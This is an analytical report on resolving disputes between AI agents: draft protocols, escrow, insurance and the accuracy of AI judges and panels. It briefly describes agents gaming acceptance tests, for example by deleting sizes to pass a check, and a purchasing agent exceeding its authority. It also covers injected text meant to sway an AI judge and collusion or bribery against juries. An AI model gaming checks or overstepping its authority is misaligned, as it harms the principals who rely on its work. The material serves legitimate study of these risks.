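The draft also contradicts itself on work that passes every test but is no use to the buyer. Under one passage, the buyer's claim goes to arbitrators, while under another, the dispute closes automatically once all the tests pass. A seller would prefer automatic closure, but a buyer that wrote poor tests would need arbitration.

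### Who should pay for the wrong Portland

The 70% award is hard to justify on the facts given. The buyer's agent chose Maine, and the hotel supplied the room it had sold. Under the draft, an agent merely carries out its principal's transactions, which suggests that the buyer made a valid booking in the wrong city and owes the full $250. Retailers such as Target already treat an agent's choices as the customer's own, according to PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* (2026). The award might be fair if the hotel could resell the room, but nothing in the example indicates that it could.

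A doubtful ruling could affect later cases too, because ADRP requires arbitrators to cite earlier rulings on similar orders or explain why they do not apply.

The buyer also lost half of its $25 fee. Under the draft, a party that wins gets its whole fee back. A party that loses forfeits half the fee if it brought new evidence and all of it if the claim was frivolous. None of these rules covers a buyer that recovers 70% of its money, and the example treats this buyer as the loser. Filing still left the buyer $162.50 better off than not filing, since it received $175 and lost $12.50 of its fee.

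The arbitrators earn 2% of the transaction's value, which they collect from the losing side's escrow. That would be $5 here, but in the example the two parties receive the whole $250, which leaves nothing for the arbitrators.

### What acceptance criteria can settle

An order under ADRP can contain four kinds of test. The first checks the text for a pattern, and the second checks that the data has the right structure. The third runs a small program that both sides have identified by its hash. The fourth only marks a requirement for human review.

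A test that required "Oregon" in the hotel's address would have caught the mistake when the agent made the booking. For the translation order, one test could count the 10,000 descriptions and another could reject any that give a size in inches. The order could also define delivery as the moment a named server receives the complete file. These three provisions would have prevented most of the dispute.

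Tests help only with problems that somebody foresees. A business that thought of testing for Oregon would probably have written "Oregon" in the order. An agent can also pass a test by doing the wrong work. A translation agent could pass the test for inches by deleting the sizes, and none of the three provisions would reveal a bad translation.

Stone therefore requires any system that uses ADRP to include a helper program that turns a plain-English order into tests. The draft does not specify how the helper works. If the helper guessed which state "Portland" was in, it would repeat the agent's mistake, so it would need to detect the ambiguity and ask which Portland was meant.

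According to the draft, without a good version of this helper, fewer than half of disputes would resolve automatically, and ADRP would not pay for itself on transactions under $10. Stone developed the design in a brainstorming session alongside a panel of agents with names such as EpistemicAuditor. Two of them dissented on this point. One guessed that the chance of a typical order having good enough criteria was 35% to 45%, and the other guessed 25%.

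The draft's other figures on automation are also poorly supported. It states that existing platforms resolve 60% to 95% of disputes automatically, and that about 40% of cases at Kleros, a decentralised arbitration service, centre on ambiguous specifications. It cites no data for either figure, so both can only be treated as Stone's own estimates until someone produces the data. One passage attributes the 60% to 95% range to Upwork, Stripe and eBay, and another to Kleros, eBay, Upwork and Mechanical Turk. The reference list gives Kleros's home page and general descriptions of the dispute processes at Upwork and Stripe, but has no entry for eBay.

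### When a claim is worth filing

A filing fee discourages weak claims, and a short calculation shows how weak a claim must be before the fee stops it. Let A be the amount claimed, f the fee and p the chance of winning. A party that wins gets A and recovers its fee. Suppose a party that loses forfeits the whole fee. The expected gain from filing is then

pA − (1 − p)f

which is positive when

p > f / (A + f)

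The hotel room claim is worth filing only if the chance of winning exceeds 25/275, or about 9%. This threshold is the same for any claim to the full price when the fee is 10%. But the minimum fee is $1, so a $3 claim is worth filing only if the chance of winning exceeds 25%.

The fee depends on the value of the whole transaction, even if only part of it is in dispute. The 800 descriptions in inches are 8% of the translation order, or $160 of work, but the fee for disputing them would be $200.

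| Claim | Amount claimed | Fee | Chance of winning needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel room | $250 | $25 | 9% |
| Small purchase | $3 | $1 | 25% |
| 800 descriptions out of 10,000 | $160 | $200 | 56% |

The retailer should therefore drop a claim for the 800 descriptions if its chance of success is 50%. If the fee were 10% of the amount claimed, the claim would be worth filing with only a 9% chance.

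If the filer also spends c on preparing the claim and cannot recover it, the chance of winning must exceed (f + c)/(A + f). For the $3 purchase, $2 of staff time would raise the threshold from 25% to 75%. Few people would pursue such a claim unless an agent could prepare it for pennies. If a losing party gets half its fee back because it brought new evidence, the threshold for the hotel room falls to about 5%.

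A 9% threshold is low enough that a company could profit from filing many poor claims. To prevent this, the draft limits each principal's disputes to 0.5% of its transactions over the past 30 days. Read literally, this rule prevents any company with fewer than 200 transactions a month from filing, which may well include the small business in the example.

### Missed deadlines and vote counts

The draft contradicts itself on what happens if the arbitrators miss their deadline. Its table of settings gives the buyer an automatic refund, but its text requires the arbitration mandate to specify the consequence and recommends holding the money in escrow while a new panel takes over.

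Under the table's rule, a buyer with a hopeless claim could win $250 by keeping the panel busy for four hours, for example by flooding it with filings. The text's rule removes that incentive, but the seller waits longer for its money. The draft sets no time limit for submitting evidence, so a party might also delay a case before the four hours begin.

The number of votes needed for a ruling is also unclear. The settings describe each panel as "3 of 5", but they also require four votes out of five for an override. The draft defines an override as a ruling that takes precedence over the agent's log, which every ruling does, so the four-vote threshold could apply to all rulings. Elsewhere, the draft says that an appeal increases the panel from three members to five. If three of five arbitrators vote for a refund, the buyer wins under a three-vote threshold but not under a four-vote one.

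The choice also affects how many arbitrators a dishonest party would have to corrupt. Stone assumes four when discussing collusion, but three would be enough if a ruling needs only three votes. Nobody could check the vote count from the ruling itself, because its format has space for only one arbitrator's signature.

### An earlier protocol for dispute messages

*Agentic Dispute Protocol* (Kotecha, 2025) instead standardises the messages and leaves the procedure to the parties. The draft defines the format of filings, responses, evidence and awards. Each step goes into a hash-chained log. The parties choose arbitration, mediation, a ruling by a technical expert, or a combination.

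In the sample claim, one company seeks $5,000 because a service took more than 200 milliseconds to respond. The claim suits this design because an expert, human or AI, could read the response times from the logs and apply a formula from the contract. The protocol would help less in the hotel room case because it has no equivalent of acceptance criteria and no rule for an ambiguous order.

The draft has no fee schedule and no appeal procedure. The dispute service may rule for the claimant when the other side does not respond, but only if the parties' own rules allow it. The draft refers to enforcement under a "Federal Dispute Act", which appears to be a mistake for the Federal Arbitration Act.

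Under Kotecha's protocol, agents file claims and respond to them. Each message also names the agent's organisation, but the draft does not state whether the agent or the organisation is legally the party. In ADRP only a principal can file, though it can name a delegate to file on its behalf. ADRP gives a lawyer and a compliance team as examples of delegates and does not rule out an AI agent, so the difference in who files may matter less in practice.

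### Recording the terms of a deal

Arbitrators cannot apply a contract if nobody can prove what it said. The Legal Context Protocol addresses this problem. The American Arbitration Association, a non-profit that administers arbitrations, launched it in June 2026 with the software company Integra Ledger, as The Paypers' *AAA and Integra Ledger launch agentic commerce legal protocol* reports.

A seller publishes a small file at a standard location on its website. According to the Legal Context Protocol's *The Standard*, the file's only required field points to the seller's legal terms, so a buying agent can find them before it pays. Software then stores a hash of the terms with the payment so neither side can later produce a different version.

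The seller may include a dispute clause but does not have to. *Level 4* of the Legal Context Protocol, an advisory part of the specification, suggests listing the method of resolution, the jurisdiction, a contact for claims, and a hash of the clause. It does not prescribe how to enforce the terms. For cheap, frequent purchases, such as the $3 purchase, it suggests checking performance before payment, because a later dispute would cost more than it is worth.

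The American Arbitration Association's *The Missing Layer in AI-Driven Commerce* lists four questions that a dispute between agents raises: who is behind an action, on whose behalf, on what terms, and with what authority. The protocol mainly answers the third. In the association's interview *Who Governs Contracts Between AI Agents?*, its president, Bridget McCormack, said that the protocol does not address models' mistakes or agents that exceed their authority. For instance, it would have preserved the Portland hotel's cancellation policy, but not that the buyer meant Portland, Oregon.

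PYMNTS reports that the protocol also halts expensive or unfamiliar purchases until a person approves them. That could have prevented the Portland mistake if a $250 room had counted as expensive and the person had noticed which state the room was in.

### Collateral and insurance

Escrow protects a fee, but not money that an agent must spend before anyone can check the result. For example, if a currency-trading agent loses its customer's $1,000, refunding its $2 fee does little to make up the loss. *Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a settlement standard for such cases that adds collateral from the service provider and cover from an insurer.

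Let M be the money at risk, D the collateral and p the insurer's estimate of the chance of failure. The premium is

p(M − D)(1 + λ)

where λ is the insurer's markup. Suppose M is $1,000, D is $500 and p is 15%. Without a markup, the customer pays a premium of $75. If the agent loses the money, the customer gets $500 from the collateral and $500 from the insurer. If the customer declines the cover or the provider refuses to post collateral, a person has to accept the full risk before the agent receives the money.

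Hua and colleagues simulated 5,000 transactions with an average failure rate of 15%. Each simulated customer estimated the risk from past results and bought cover if the expected loss exceeded the premium.

| Markup | Customers choosing cover | Reduction in customers' losses | Insurer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.6% | 61% | Insolvent |
| 100% | 12.6% | 24% | Solvent |

A 10% markup was enough to keep the insurer solvent, but the insurer in these runs knew the true risk of every transaction, which a real insurer would not. When the researchers made it miss risks, it lost far more money, even though more customers bought the cover because it looked cheap.

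The simulation also revealed the true outcome of every transaction, so nobody disputed whether an agent had failed. In the proposed standard, an "evaluator" decides whether it has. Hua and colleagues leave open which failures software should settle and which need a human ruling. Collateral therefore guarantees that money is available after a ruling, but the parties still need a way to get one. An insurer also has an interest in the result, since it saves money whenever the evaluator finds that the agent succeeded.

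### Keeping track of an amended deal

Some disputes arise because the parties changed a deal and disagree about which of the original terms still apply. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Collaboration Contracts for Cross-Organizational Industrial Agents*, give the example of a road closure that delays a delivery of 90 units. The carrier's agent proposes a new date, but the proposal may not mention the buyer's duty to pay after accepting the goods, which still stands.

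Their software keeps a ledger of every open obligation. An amendment must specify what happens to each one, and every affected company has to approve a hash of the exact text. If anyone changes a word, the companies have to approve the new text. The old version stays in force until all the approvals are in, so an agent can't change the terms just by writing "accept" in a message.

The researchers tested these checks one at a time in simulated deals. In 50 difficult cases, agents reached the correct result 37 times when the software took the list of obligations from its ledger, and 16 times when it relied on the agents' own proposals. Another check required amendments to cover obligations that had not yet come due, such as payment after acceptance. Agents reached the correct result in 1 of 50 cases with that check and in 10 without it. The records are not detailed enough to show whether the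 check blocked legitimate progress or the agents had been taking unsafe shortcuts without it.

In another 477 cases, two versions of the software each produced correct results only about 11% of the time. The agents attempted the action the case called for in 5.7% of cases with one version and 8.0% with the other. All the agents ran on a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters, and a stronger model might do much better.

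When the parties approve an exact text, that settles what they agreed to, but they can still dispute whether a delivery happened or what an unclear word meant. In the Portland example, both sides would have approved an order that said "Portland" and still disagreed about what it meant. Wang and colleagues note that the ledger cannot expose false reports if the people who certify deliveries collude, so the companies need audits or a separate dispute procedure.

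### How far each proposal has got

None of these proposals has published results from real disputes between agents.

| Proposal | Status | Evidence of use |
|---|---|---|
| Stone's dispute protocol | Individual draft, expires in March 2027 | None reported |
| Kotecha's dispute protocol | Individual draft, expired in April 2026 | Kotecha's company, Consulate, runs what the draft calls the first production deployment, but the draft gives no case results |
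| Legal Context Protocol | Launched in June 2026 | Meetings with payment and technology companies |
| Collateral standard | Research proposal with public code | Simulation only |
| Collaboration contracts | Research software | Simulated deals only |

The example registry in Kotecha's draft includes an AI arbitrator with 15,420 completed cases, but this is sample data that illustrates the format, not a track record.

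The Legal Context Protocol has the strongest institution behind it, but its specification may still change. In May 2026 its website labelled it a draft, and its sponsors planned to hand it over to the Linux Foundation, which hosts several other agent protocols. Law360's *American Arbitration Association CEO Departs After 3 Years* reports that McCormack, who led the project for the association, was due to step down on 2 October.

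### Who is bound by an agent's agreement

An AI agent is not a legal person, so it cannot owe the translation firm $2,000 or take the retailer to arbitration, but its principal can. Stone bases this on two sources of American law. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of the case law, treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. Section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that nearly every state has adopted, allows electronic agents to form a contract even if no person reviews the terms.

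An agent can still agree to something its principal never authorised. The principal may then become bound by ratification, which means accepting the deal afterwards, for example by keeping the goods. The American Arbitration Association gives the example of a manufacturer whose misconfigured purchasing agent accepts 12,000 contracts over a weekend. The contracts make the manufacturer pay for claims caused by its suppliers' own conduct. On Monday, staff receive the goods and pay the invoices as usual.

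McCormack thinks the manufacturer has by then ratified most of the contracts, because it accepted the benefits with notice of the terms. This depends on whether a company has notice of terms that only its software has read. If it does, a company could also be bound by an arbitration clause that nobody there has seen. A good record of the terms would help a court decide this, but it could also count against the manufacturer by showing that its agent received the clause.

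Even a valid purchase does not necessarily commit the buyer to arbitration. Section 2 of the Federal Arbitration Act makes a written agreement to arbitrate enforceable, except on grounds that would invalidate any contract, such as fraud. Stone designed the arbitration mandate to serve as this agreement. The company signs the mandate itself before its agent starts trading, so it would struggle to argue later that the agent had no authority to accept arbitration.

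But only one company signs each mandate, and an agreement needs two parties. Suppose the retailer's mandate names Delaware law and a refund if the arbitrators miss their deadline, while the translation firm's names New York law and payment to the seller. The draft has no rule for choosing between them. If a party challenges the validity of the arrangement, ADRP stops and waits for an outside legal forum, so a party that expects to lose can use a challenge to delay. Stone also tells developers not to promise that a court will compel arbitration.

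Escrow reduces the need for a court but limits what a ruling can award. An ADRP ruling can only release the money, refund it or divide it. If the late descriptions cost the retailer $5,000 in sales, it can recover at most the $2,000 in escrow, and the draft does not settle whether it may sue for the rest. An award under Kotecha's protocol can order payment of any amount, but if the loser refuses to pay, the winner needs a court to enforce the award.

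That court may examine how the arbitrators reached their decision. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* describes an apparently novel Canadian decision setting aside an award for overreliance on AI. A company that takes a large claim to an AI panel could therefore win an award it cannot collect.

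## The reliability of AI judges and panels

In Stone's draft, a panel of AI arbitrators decides the $250 hotel dispute, and a program then pays out the money without a person reviewing the case. The American Arbitration Association has also developed a platform for AI-driven arbitration, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* Whether such rulings deserve trust depends on how often an AI judge is right and whether a panel is right more often than a single judge.

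### How a model is made to judge

Most AI judges are general-purpose language models. A developer gives the model a record of the case, a standard to apply and a format for the ruling. For the translation order, the record might contain the order, both delivery logs, the 800 rejected descriptions and a statement from each company. The standard would be the contract and any rule for reading unclear terms. The format might let the judge pay the firm, refund the retailer or divide the $2,000, and require a paragraph of reasons. If it allowed only payment or refund, even an excellent judge could not divide the money.

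Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, show how these choices affect rulings. They gave GPT-4o, a 2024 model, the file of a simulated war crimes appeal. The file contained the agreed facts, both sides' briefs, the statute, an earlier ruling as precedent, and the trial court's judgment. They told the model it was an appeals judge and asked it to affirm or reverse the conviction and explain why in a paragraph.

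The trial judgments averaged about 164,000 words, more than GPT-4o could process at once, so the researchers first had it summarise the judgments and the precedents. Summaries can omit details that decide a case. Posner and Saran later repeated the experiment 14 times with different models and settings. The defendant's character had no measurable effect in the six repeats that used summaries. It had an effect in four of the eight that used the full documents, although in one of those four the effect was in the opposite direction. The two sets of repeats used different models, so the summaries may not be the only cause of the difference.

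The wording of the task can also affect an AI judge's answers. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to act as a legal scholar and assess the trial court's decision, it followed precedent more closely than it had as a judge, but the defendant's character began to affect its answers. Telling it to follow one of five legal philosophies changed its reasons but not its ruling.

Some newer judges are decision models, which give no reasons and return only a probability for each permitted answer, such as 70% for the buyer and 30% for the seller. They are inexpensive to run, but the losing side has no reasoning to check. A language model's written reasons only partly solve this problem, because they may not be what produced the ruling. Posner made this point in a lecture, according to the University of Chicago Law School. Human judges have the same problem to some degree. In the war crimes experiment,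 the defendant's character influenced the judges' rulings, but none of them mentioned it.

### AI and human judges on the same cases

The war crimes case came from earlier experiments by Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn with 31 American federal judges and 91 law students. It had four versions, which paired a sympathetic or unsympathetic defendant with precedent supporting conviction or reversal. Posner and Saran ran GPT-4o 25 times on each version. The table shows how often each group upheld the conviction, calculated from the differences they report.

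| | Precedent supports conviction | Precedent supports reversal |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98% | 76% |
| Law students | 92% | 60% |
| Federal judges | 65% | 86% |

GPT-4o and the students tended to follow precedent, unlike the judges. When precedent supported conviction, the judges always upheld the unsympathetic defendant's conviction but upheld the sympathetic defendant's only 40% of the time. Three of the judges gave reasons that contradicted their ruling, which GPT-4o never did.

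Posner and Saran's conclusion that GPT-4o applies precedent correctly is generous, because the model upheld about three-quarters of the convictions even when precedent pointed to reversal. They suggest that it may lean towards affirming, as most appeals courts do. However, the precedent was not binding, so these rulings were not necessarily wrong.

Posner and Saran's next experiment in *Silicon Formalism* (2026) had a more definite answer. It used a car accident case that Klerman and Spamann had given to 61 federal judges. The injured passenger's pain and other non-financial losses came to $750,000. Nebraska law would allow the full amount, while Kansas law would cap it at $250,000. A Wyoming court had to apply the law of the state where the accident happened. A South Dakota court had to apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute, which the experiment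 treated as the state where both parties lived.

GPT-5 chose the legally correct state in all 200 runs, while the human judges did so 52% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro also followed the law every time. Only older models without step-by-step reasoning did worse than the judges, and the difference was small.

The 200 runs are weaker evidence than 200 different cases would be, because they cover only eight versions of one case, with 25 runs of each. They show that GPT-5 is very stable on this case, but not how it would do on others. Some of the judges' departures from the expected answer may have been deliberate. The judges applied the Kansas cap in 31% of cases, although the law called for it in 46%, which suggests that some thought the cap unjust to a badly injured passenger. The South Dakota standard arguably allowed them to act on that view.

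The two experiments raise the question of whether following rules strictly makes a better judge. Posner and Saran argue in *Judge AI* that GPT-4o was probably worse than the professionals because it ruled like a student, and few people would want students as judges. That argument assumes the professionals had good reasons to depart from precedent, which the experiment cannot show. In the car accident case, a party would have had roughly even odds of getting the ruling the law called for from the professionals.

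For small commercial disputes, strict rule-following is mostly an advantage, because companies write contracts to know the outcome in advance. A strict judge would probably have made the buyer pay for the room in Portland, Maine, instead of awarding the buyer 70% of the price. But the same judge might enforce a badly written acceptance test and make a buyer pay for useless work. Posner and Saran suggest limiting AI judges to low-stakes disputes that depend on applying rules mechanically, and allowing human judges to review the rulings.

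### How often AI judges are right

Larger tests of AI judges usually ask a model which of two answers to a question is better. This resembles a dispute in which each side gives its own account, although the answers are much shorter than a case file. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 models this way and collected about 541,000 judgments. One benchmark they used, JudgeBench, has 350 items labelled for correctness rather than taste.

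| Model | Released | Correct on JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 96.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 95.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 81.2% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 66.7% |
| Qwen 3 8B | April 2025 | 64.5% |

GPT-4o was right only about two-thirds of the time, while random guessing between two answers would be right half the time.

General rankings are a poor guide to choosing a judge. On another benchmark, which measures agreement with human preferences, all 21 models scored between 79% and 85%. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on that benchmark but near the bottom on JudgeBench. A dispute platform therefore needs to test its judge on past disputes of the kind it will decide.

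An AI judge may also be less accurate in real disputes than on a benchmark. Parties tend to settle when both can predict the ruling, so the cases that reach a judge will usually be difficult.

Consistency is easier to measure than accuracy, but it can be misleading, since a judge that always chose the first answer would be perfectly consistent and useless. In tests by Norman and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B gave nearly the same verdicts each time they were given the same material. Yet an answer's position moved its chance of winning away from 50% by about 12 percentage points with Gemini and 19 with Qwen.

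Older models were often inconsistent as well. Andrew Blair-Stanek and Benjamin Van Durme asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 to decide hypothetical legal disputes. Some models gave unstable answers to up to half of the questions, even with settings meant to remove randomness, according to the review in *Silicon Formalism*. Newer models are more consistent. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026), five language models from 2026 judged the same pairs of answers to users' questions twice and repeated between 91% and 98% of their verdicts.

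### Order, tone and weak arguments

Lukassen and colleagues also changed details that should not affect the verdict, such as which answer came first. They counted how many verdicts changed, then subtracted the number that changed when they repeated the question unchanged. Reversing the order of the answers changed at most 6 verdicts in 100 for the five newer models, compared with 37 and 21 for two models from 2024.

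Some models still show the order effect. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) found that MiniMax-M2.7 changed 14.7% of its verdicts when they reversed the answers. Their test used deliberately tricky pairs and did not subtract random changes, so the two results are not directly comparable. A platform can avoid the problem by judging every case in both orders. The newer models cost between $0.31 and $7.28 per thousand short judgments, so judging each case twice would add little to the cost of a dispute.

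Tone is harder to correct for. Lukassen and colleagues used answers rewritten to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful. When the better answer had such a tone, the accuracy of a typical decision model fell from 99% to 42%. The newer language models were also biased by tone. The rewriting may also have made the answers less clear, so some of the changed verdicts could be reasonable. Even so, a company with a good case may lose if its agent writes an indignant statement.

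Earlier studies found that language models rated an answer higher if it cited a source, but the decision models rated such answers lower. When the researchers added an invented citation to the worse answer, a typical decision model's accuracy rose from 66% to 81%, and when they added one to the better answer, accuracy fell to 41%. Marking down an answer for a false source is sensible, but the citation did not indicate which answer was better. The experiment does not show how the judges would treat genuine sources.

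GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured answers padded with text that did not improve them, but all five newer language models marked down a better answer when it contained padding. A party therefore has little to gain from sending a newer judge a long submission, and may harm a good case by doing so.

Poor reasoning can be hard to spot in legal writing that looks competent. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) compares GPT-4o with the human examiners for Poland's National Board of Appeal. GPT-4o had the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis, but it marked every AI-written answer higher than the examiners did. It gave 90 points to the best answer and 85 to a much worse one. It also overlooked many of the weaknesses the examiners identified.

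An AI judge that is swayed by skilful writing would favour the party with the better advocate, so a company could win disputes by paying for a stronger model. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to test for this. AI advocates of varying ability write arguments for both sides of real disputes, and the test examines how far the judge's decisions depend on the quality of the advocacy. A platform could run the same test before adopting a judge.

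A party's submissions can contain text meant to sway the judge rather than inform it, so the judge should treat everything the parties submit as evidence, never as instructions.

### When the judge and an agent share a model

If the translation firm's agent and the judge run on the same model, the judge might favour the firm. It might give higher ratings to writing that resembles its own, or miss the agent's mistakes because it makes the same ones.

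One problem with AI judges is self-preference, which *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) defines as a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs over those of other models. The size of this bias is hard to measure because a strong model's answers may be better. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) describes studies that address this by using tasks with verifiable answers, so that a preference for correct answers does not count as bias. It also cites evidence that judges favour other models from their own family and models that behave like them.

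There is clearer evidence that AI judges share mistakes with the models they judge. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) had a model mark other models' multiple-choice answers by comparing them with its own. It overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. It underrated more accurate models because it rejected their correct answers when its own were wrong.

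In the translation dispute, a judge might read "due at noon" as the firm's agent did and never consider the retailer's reading. Removing the companies' names from the file would not prevent this. A judge from a different model family would probably help, but models from different companies also share many errors, which matters even more when a platform relies on a panel.

### What the jury theorem promises

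The case for panels rests on Condorcet's jury theorem, also from 1785. Suppose an odd number of judges, n, choose between two answers, one of which is right. Each judge is right with probability p, and their errors are independent, meaning that one judge's mistake does not make another's more likely. The probability that the majority is right is

P = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, for k from (n + 1)/2 to n

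where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k judges from n. If p is above one half, P rises as the panel grows and approaches certainty. If p is below one half, P falls towards zero.

If five judges err independently and each is right 80% of the time, there is a 20.5% chance that exactly three are right, a 41.0% chance that four are, and a 32.8% chance that all five are, so the majority is right 94.2% of the time. But if each judge were right only 40% of the time, as could happen with a contract that most models misread, the majority would be right 31.7% of the time.

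If five judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 94.2% of the time. If the judges are instead all right or all wrong together in half of all cases, still with 80% accuracy, the panel is no better than a single judge in those cases. The majority's overall accuracy then falls to 87.1%, the average of 94.2% and 80%.

A platform can also require four votes out of five for a ruling. The table compares the two rules.

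| | Independent judges | Judges who share one draw in half of all cases |
|---|---|---|
| Three votes needed: right | 94.2% | 87.1% |
| Four votes needed: undecided | 25.6% | 12.8% |
| Four votes needed: right when decided | 99.1% | 88.1% |

When the judges err independently, the four-vote rule leaves about a quarter of cases undecided but is almost always right in the rest. When they share errors, it decides more cases and is wrong in nearly 12% of them. Agreement is therefore good evidence that a ruling is correct only if the judges are unlikely to make the same mistakes. For a panel like the one in Stone's draft, the arbitrators' independence could matter more than whether a ruling needs three votes or four.

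### Shared errors in real panels

Kim and colleagues measured how often language models make the same mistakes. In one dataset, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Random errors would have matched a third of the time. In another dataset, with 349 models, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random errors.

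Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Replacing every judge on a panel with a more accurate one could therefore reduce individual errors but make the remaining ones harder to outvote.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the effect on panels directly. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer was the majority view of 100 people. Kohli then used a standard formula to estimate how many independent judges the panel was worth:

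effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for identical ones. The measured correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2 independent votes. With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

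| Task | Panel of nine | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, first set | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Sentence pairs, second set | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Choosing the more plausible explanation | 88.7% | 91.2% |

If the judges' errors had been independent, the panel would have been right about 94% of the time on the first set. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong in 9.1% of those cases. More elaborate ways of counting votes, such as giving more weight to accurate judges, recovered at most 11% of the shortfall.

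The comparison with the best single judge is somewhat unfair to panels, because Kohli could identify that judge only by knowing the right answers. A platform without that information might pick an average judge. Earlier research also found that panels of smaller, varied models can outperform a single large one. The sentences were ambiguous enough for people to disagree about them, so some of the "errors" were minority opinions. Disputes over contract wording probably resemble this task more than disputes over arithmetic do.

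Asking one model several times adds even less. Yang and colleagues made juries this way, and for models in the Qwen3 family, the jurors' errors had a correlation of 0.94 to 0.97. The smallest of these models was right 46.3% of the time alone, 47.5% with three votes and 48.2% with five. The correlation for MiniMax models was lower, at 0.66 to 0.71, but still much higher than the correlation between the different models in Kohli's panel.

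Discussion between judges can produce larger gains, although these may come from the stronger judge alone. When Yang and colleagues had a weak Qwen3 model debate the much stronger GLM-5.1, the pair's final decisions were right 89.7% of the time. GLM-5.1 alone was right 90.0% of the time on the same questions. The software also did not record when it had replaced an unreadable answer with a default, so it is unclear how much the discussion contributed.

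Decision models do not offer much independence either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) describes them in its subtitle as "wrong in the same places" as language models. Lukassen and colleagues likewise found that the same questions tended to change the verdicts of both kinds of judge. Many decision models are themselves modified language models.

A panel should therefore have members that work in different ways. For the late delivery, a program that checks the server's records would add more than another language model reading the same statements. The judges also need good evidence, because five independent models will probably all be wrong if they rely on the same false log.

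### Paying jurors to agree

Some systems try to make jurors careful by paying them according to whether their votes match the majority's. The best-known example is Kleros, an arbitration service launched in 2018. People deposit tokens for a chance to serve, and the software draws jurors at random, favouring those with larger deposits. Jurors who vote with the majority share the fees and the tokens that the minority forfeits. The losing party can appeal to a larger jury.

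The software cannot determine which answer is true, so it pays jurors for agreeing with one another. The idea comes from the economist Thomas Schelling, who observed that people who cannot communicate often coordinate on an obvious choice. If every juror expects the others to study the evidence and vote honestly, the truth is the obvious choice.

A simplified example shows why this can work. Suppose five jurors each study the evidence and reach the right answer 80% of the time, independently of each other. Before the jurors see the evidence, each side is equally likely to be right. A juror gains $10 for voting with the majority and loses $10 otherwise. If the other four vote honestly, a juror who also votes honestly will be in the majority 81.4% of the time, for an average gain of $6.29. A juror who votes against its own conclusion will be in the majority only 33.9% of the time, for an average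 loss of $3.22.

But voting without regard to the evidence can also be a stable outcome. If all five jurors always vote for the buyer, each is in the majority every time and gains $10 without reading the file. A juror who votes for the seller instead loses $10, even if the seller is right. The payment therefore encourages jurors to vote the way they expect the others to vote. A juror who is 90% sure that the seller is right, but thinks there is a 70% chance that the jury will favour the buyer, earns more by voting for the buyer. This conflict is most likely when the truth is hard to see and a misleading clue is obvious to everyone.

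A party can also exploit the payments to jurors. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, described one way to do this in 2015. In the example above, suppose the seller credibly promises $21 to any juror who votes for it and ends up in the minority. If the buyer wins anyway, that juror makes $11 instead of the $10 for voting with the majority. If the seller wins, the juror makes the usual $10. Voting for the seller is never worse and sometimes better, so every juror has a reason to do it. If they all do, the seller wins and owes the jurors nothing. Appeals to larger juries make the promise harder to finance, because the seller must convince more jurors that it could pay.

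In a Mexican rental dispute, a human arbitrator put the question to a Kleros jury and included its answer in the award, which a court there enforced in 2021. A Kleros ruling can therefore reach a court through ordinary arbitration, but one case is little evidence of how often the juries are right.

GenLayer, a blockchain project, uses a jury of computers called validators, each connected to a language model. One validator proposes a result and the others vote on whether to accept it. An appeal brings in more validators. The project's designers cite Condorcet's theorem in support of this design. In some cases, the validators work out their own answers and compare them with the proposal, but in others they only check whether the proposal is acceptable, which makes it easier for a plausible mistake to pass.

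The theorem's result depends on validators making independent errors, and Kohli's results suggest that adding models will not make their errors independent. Paying validators to agree could make the problem worse, because their owners choose which models to run. Suppose three of five validators run the same model, which is right 80% of the time, and always give identical answers. The owner of another validator considers using a model that is right 90% of the time and whose errors are independent of the common model's. The two models would agree 74% of the time, so the owner would be in the majority that often with the better model and every time with the common one.

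Under the $10 payments, the more accurate model would earn an average of $4.80 per case, while the common model would earn $10. Each owner therefore has a reason to abandon the independent judgement that the jury needs. A platform could counter this by mixing in past cases whose answers it has verified and paying validators for getting those right.

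## When a dispute should go to a human

AI judges make mistakes, and judges on the same panel often make the same ones, so a platform needs a rule for when to send a dispute to a human arbiter. The simplest rule is to do so when the value of the human's greater accuracy exceeds the cost of human review.

### When human review is worth its cost

Let a be the AI judge's error rate, h the human's error rate, L the loss from a wrong ruling, and c the cost of human review, including the cost of waiting for it. An AI ruling has an expected loss of aL. A human ruling has an expected loss of hL and also costs c. The human is the better choice when aL > hL + c. If the human is the more accurate of the two, this is the same as

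L > c / (a − h)
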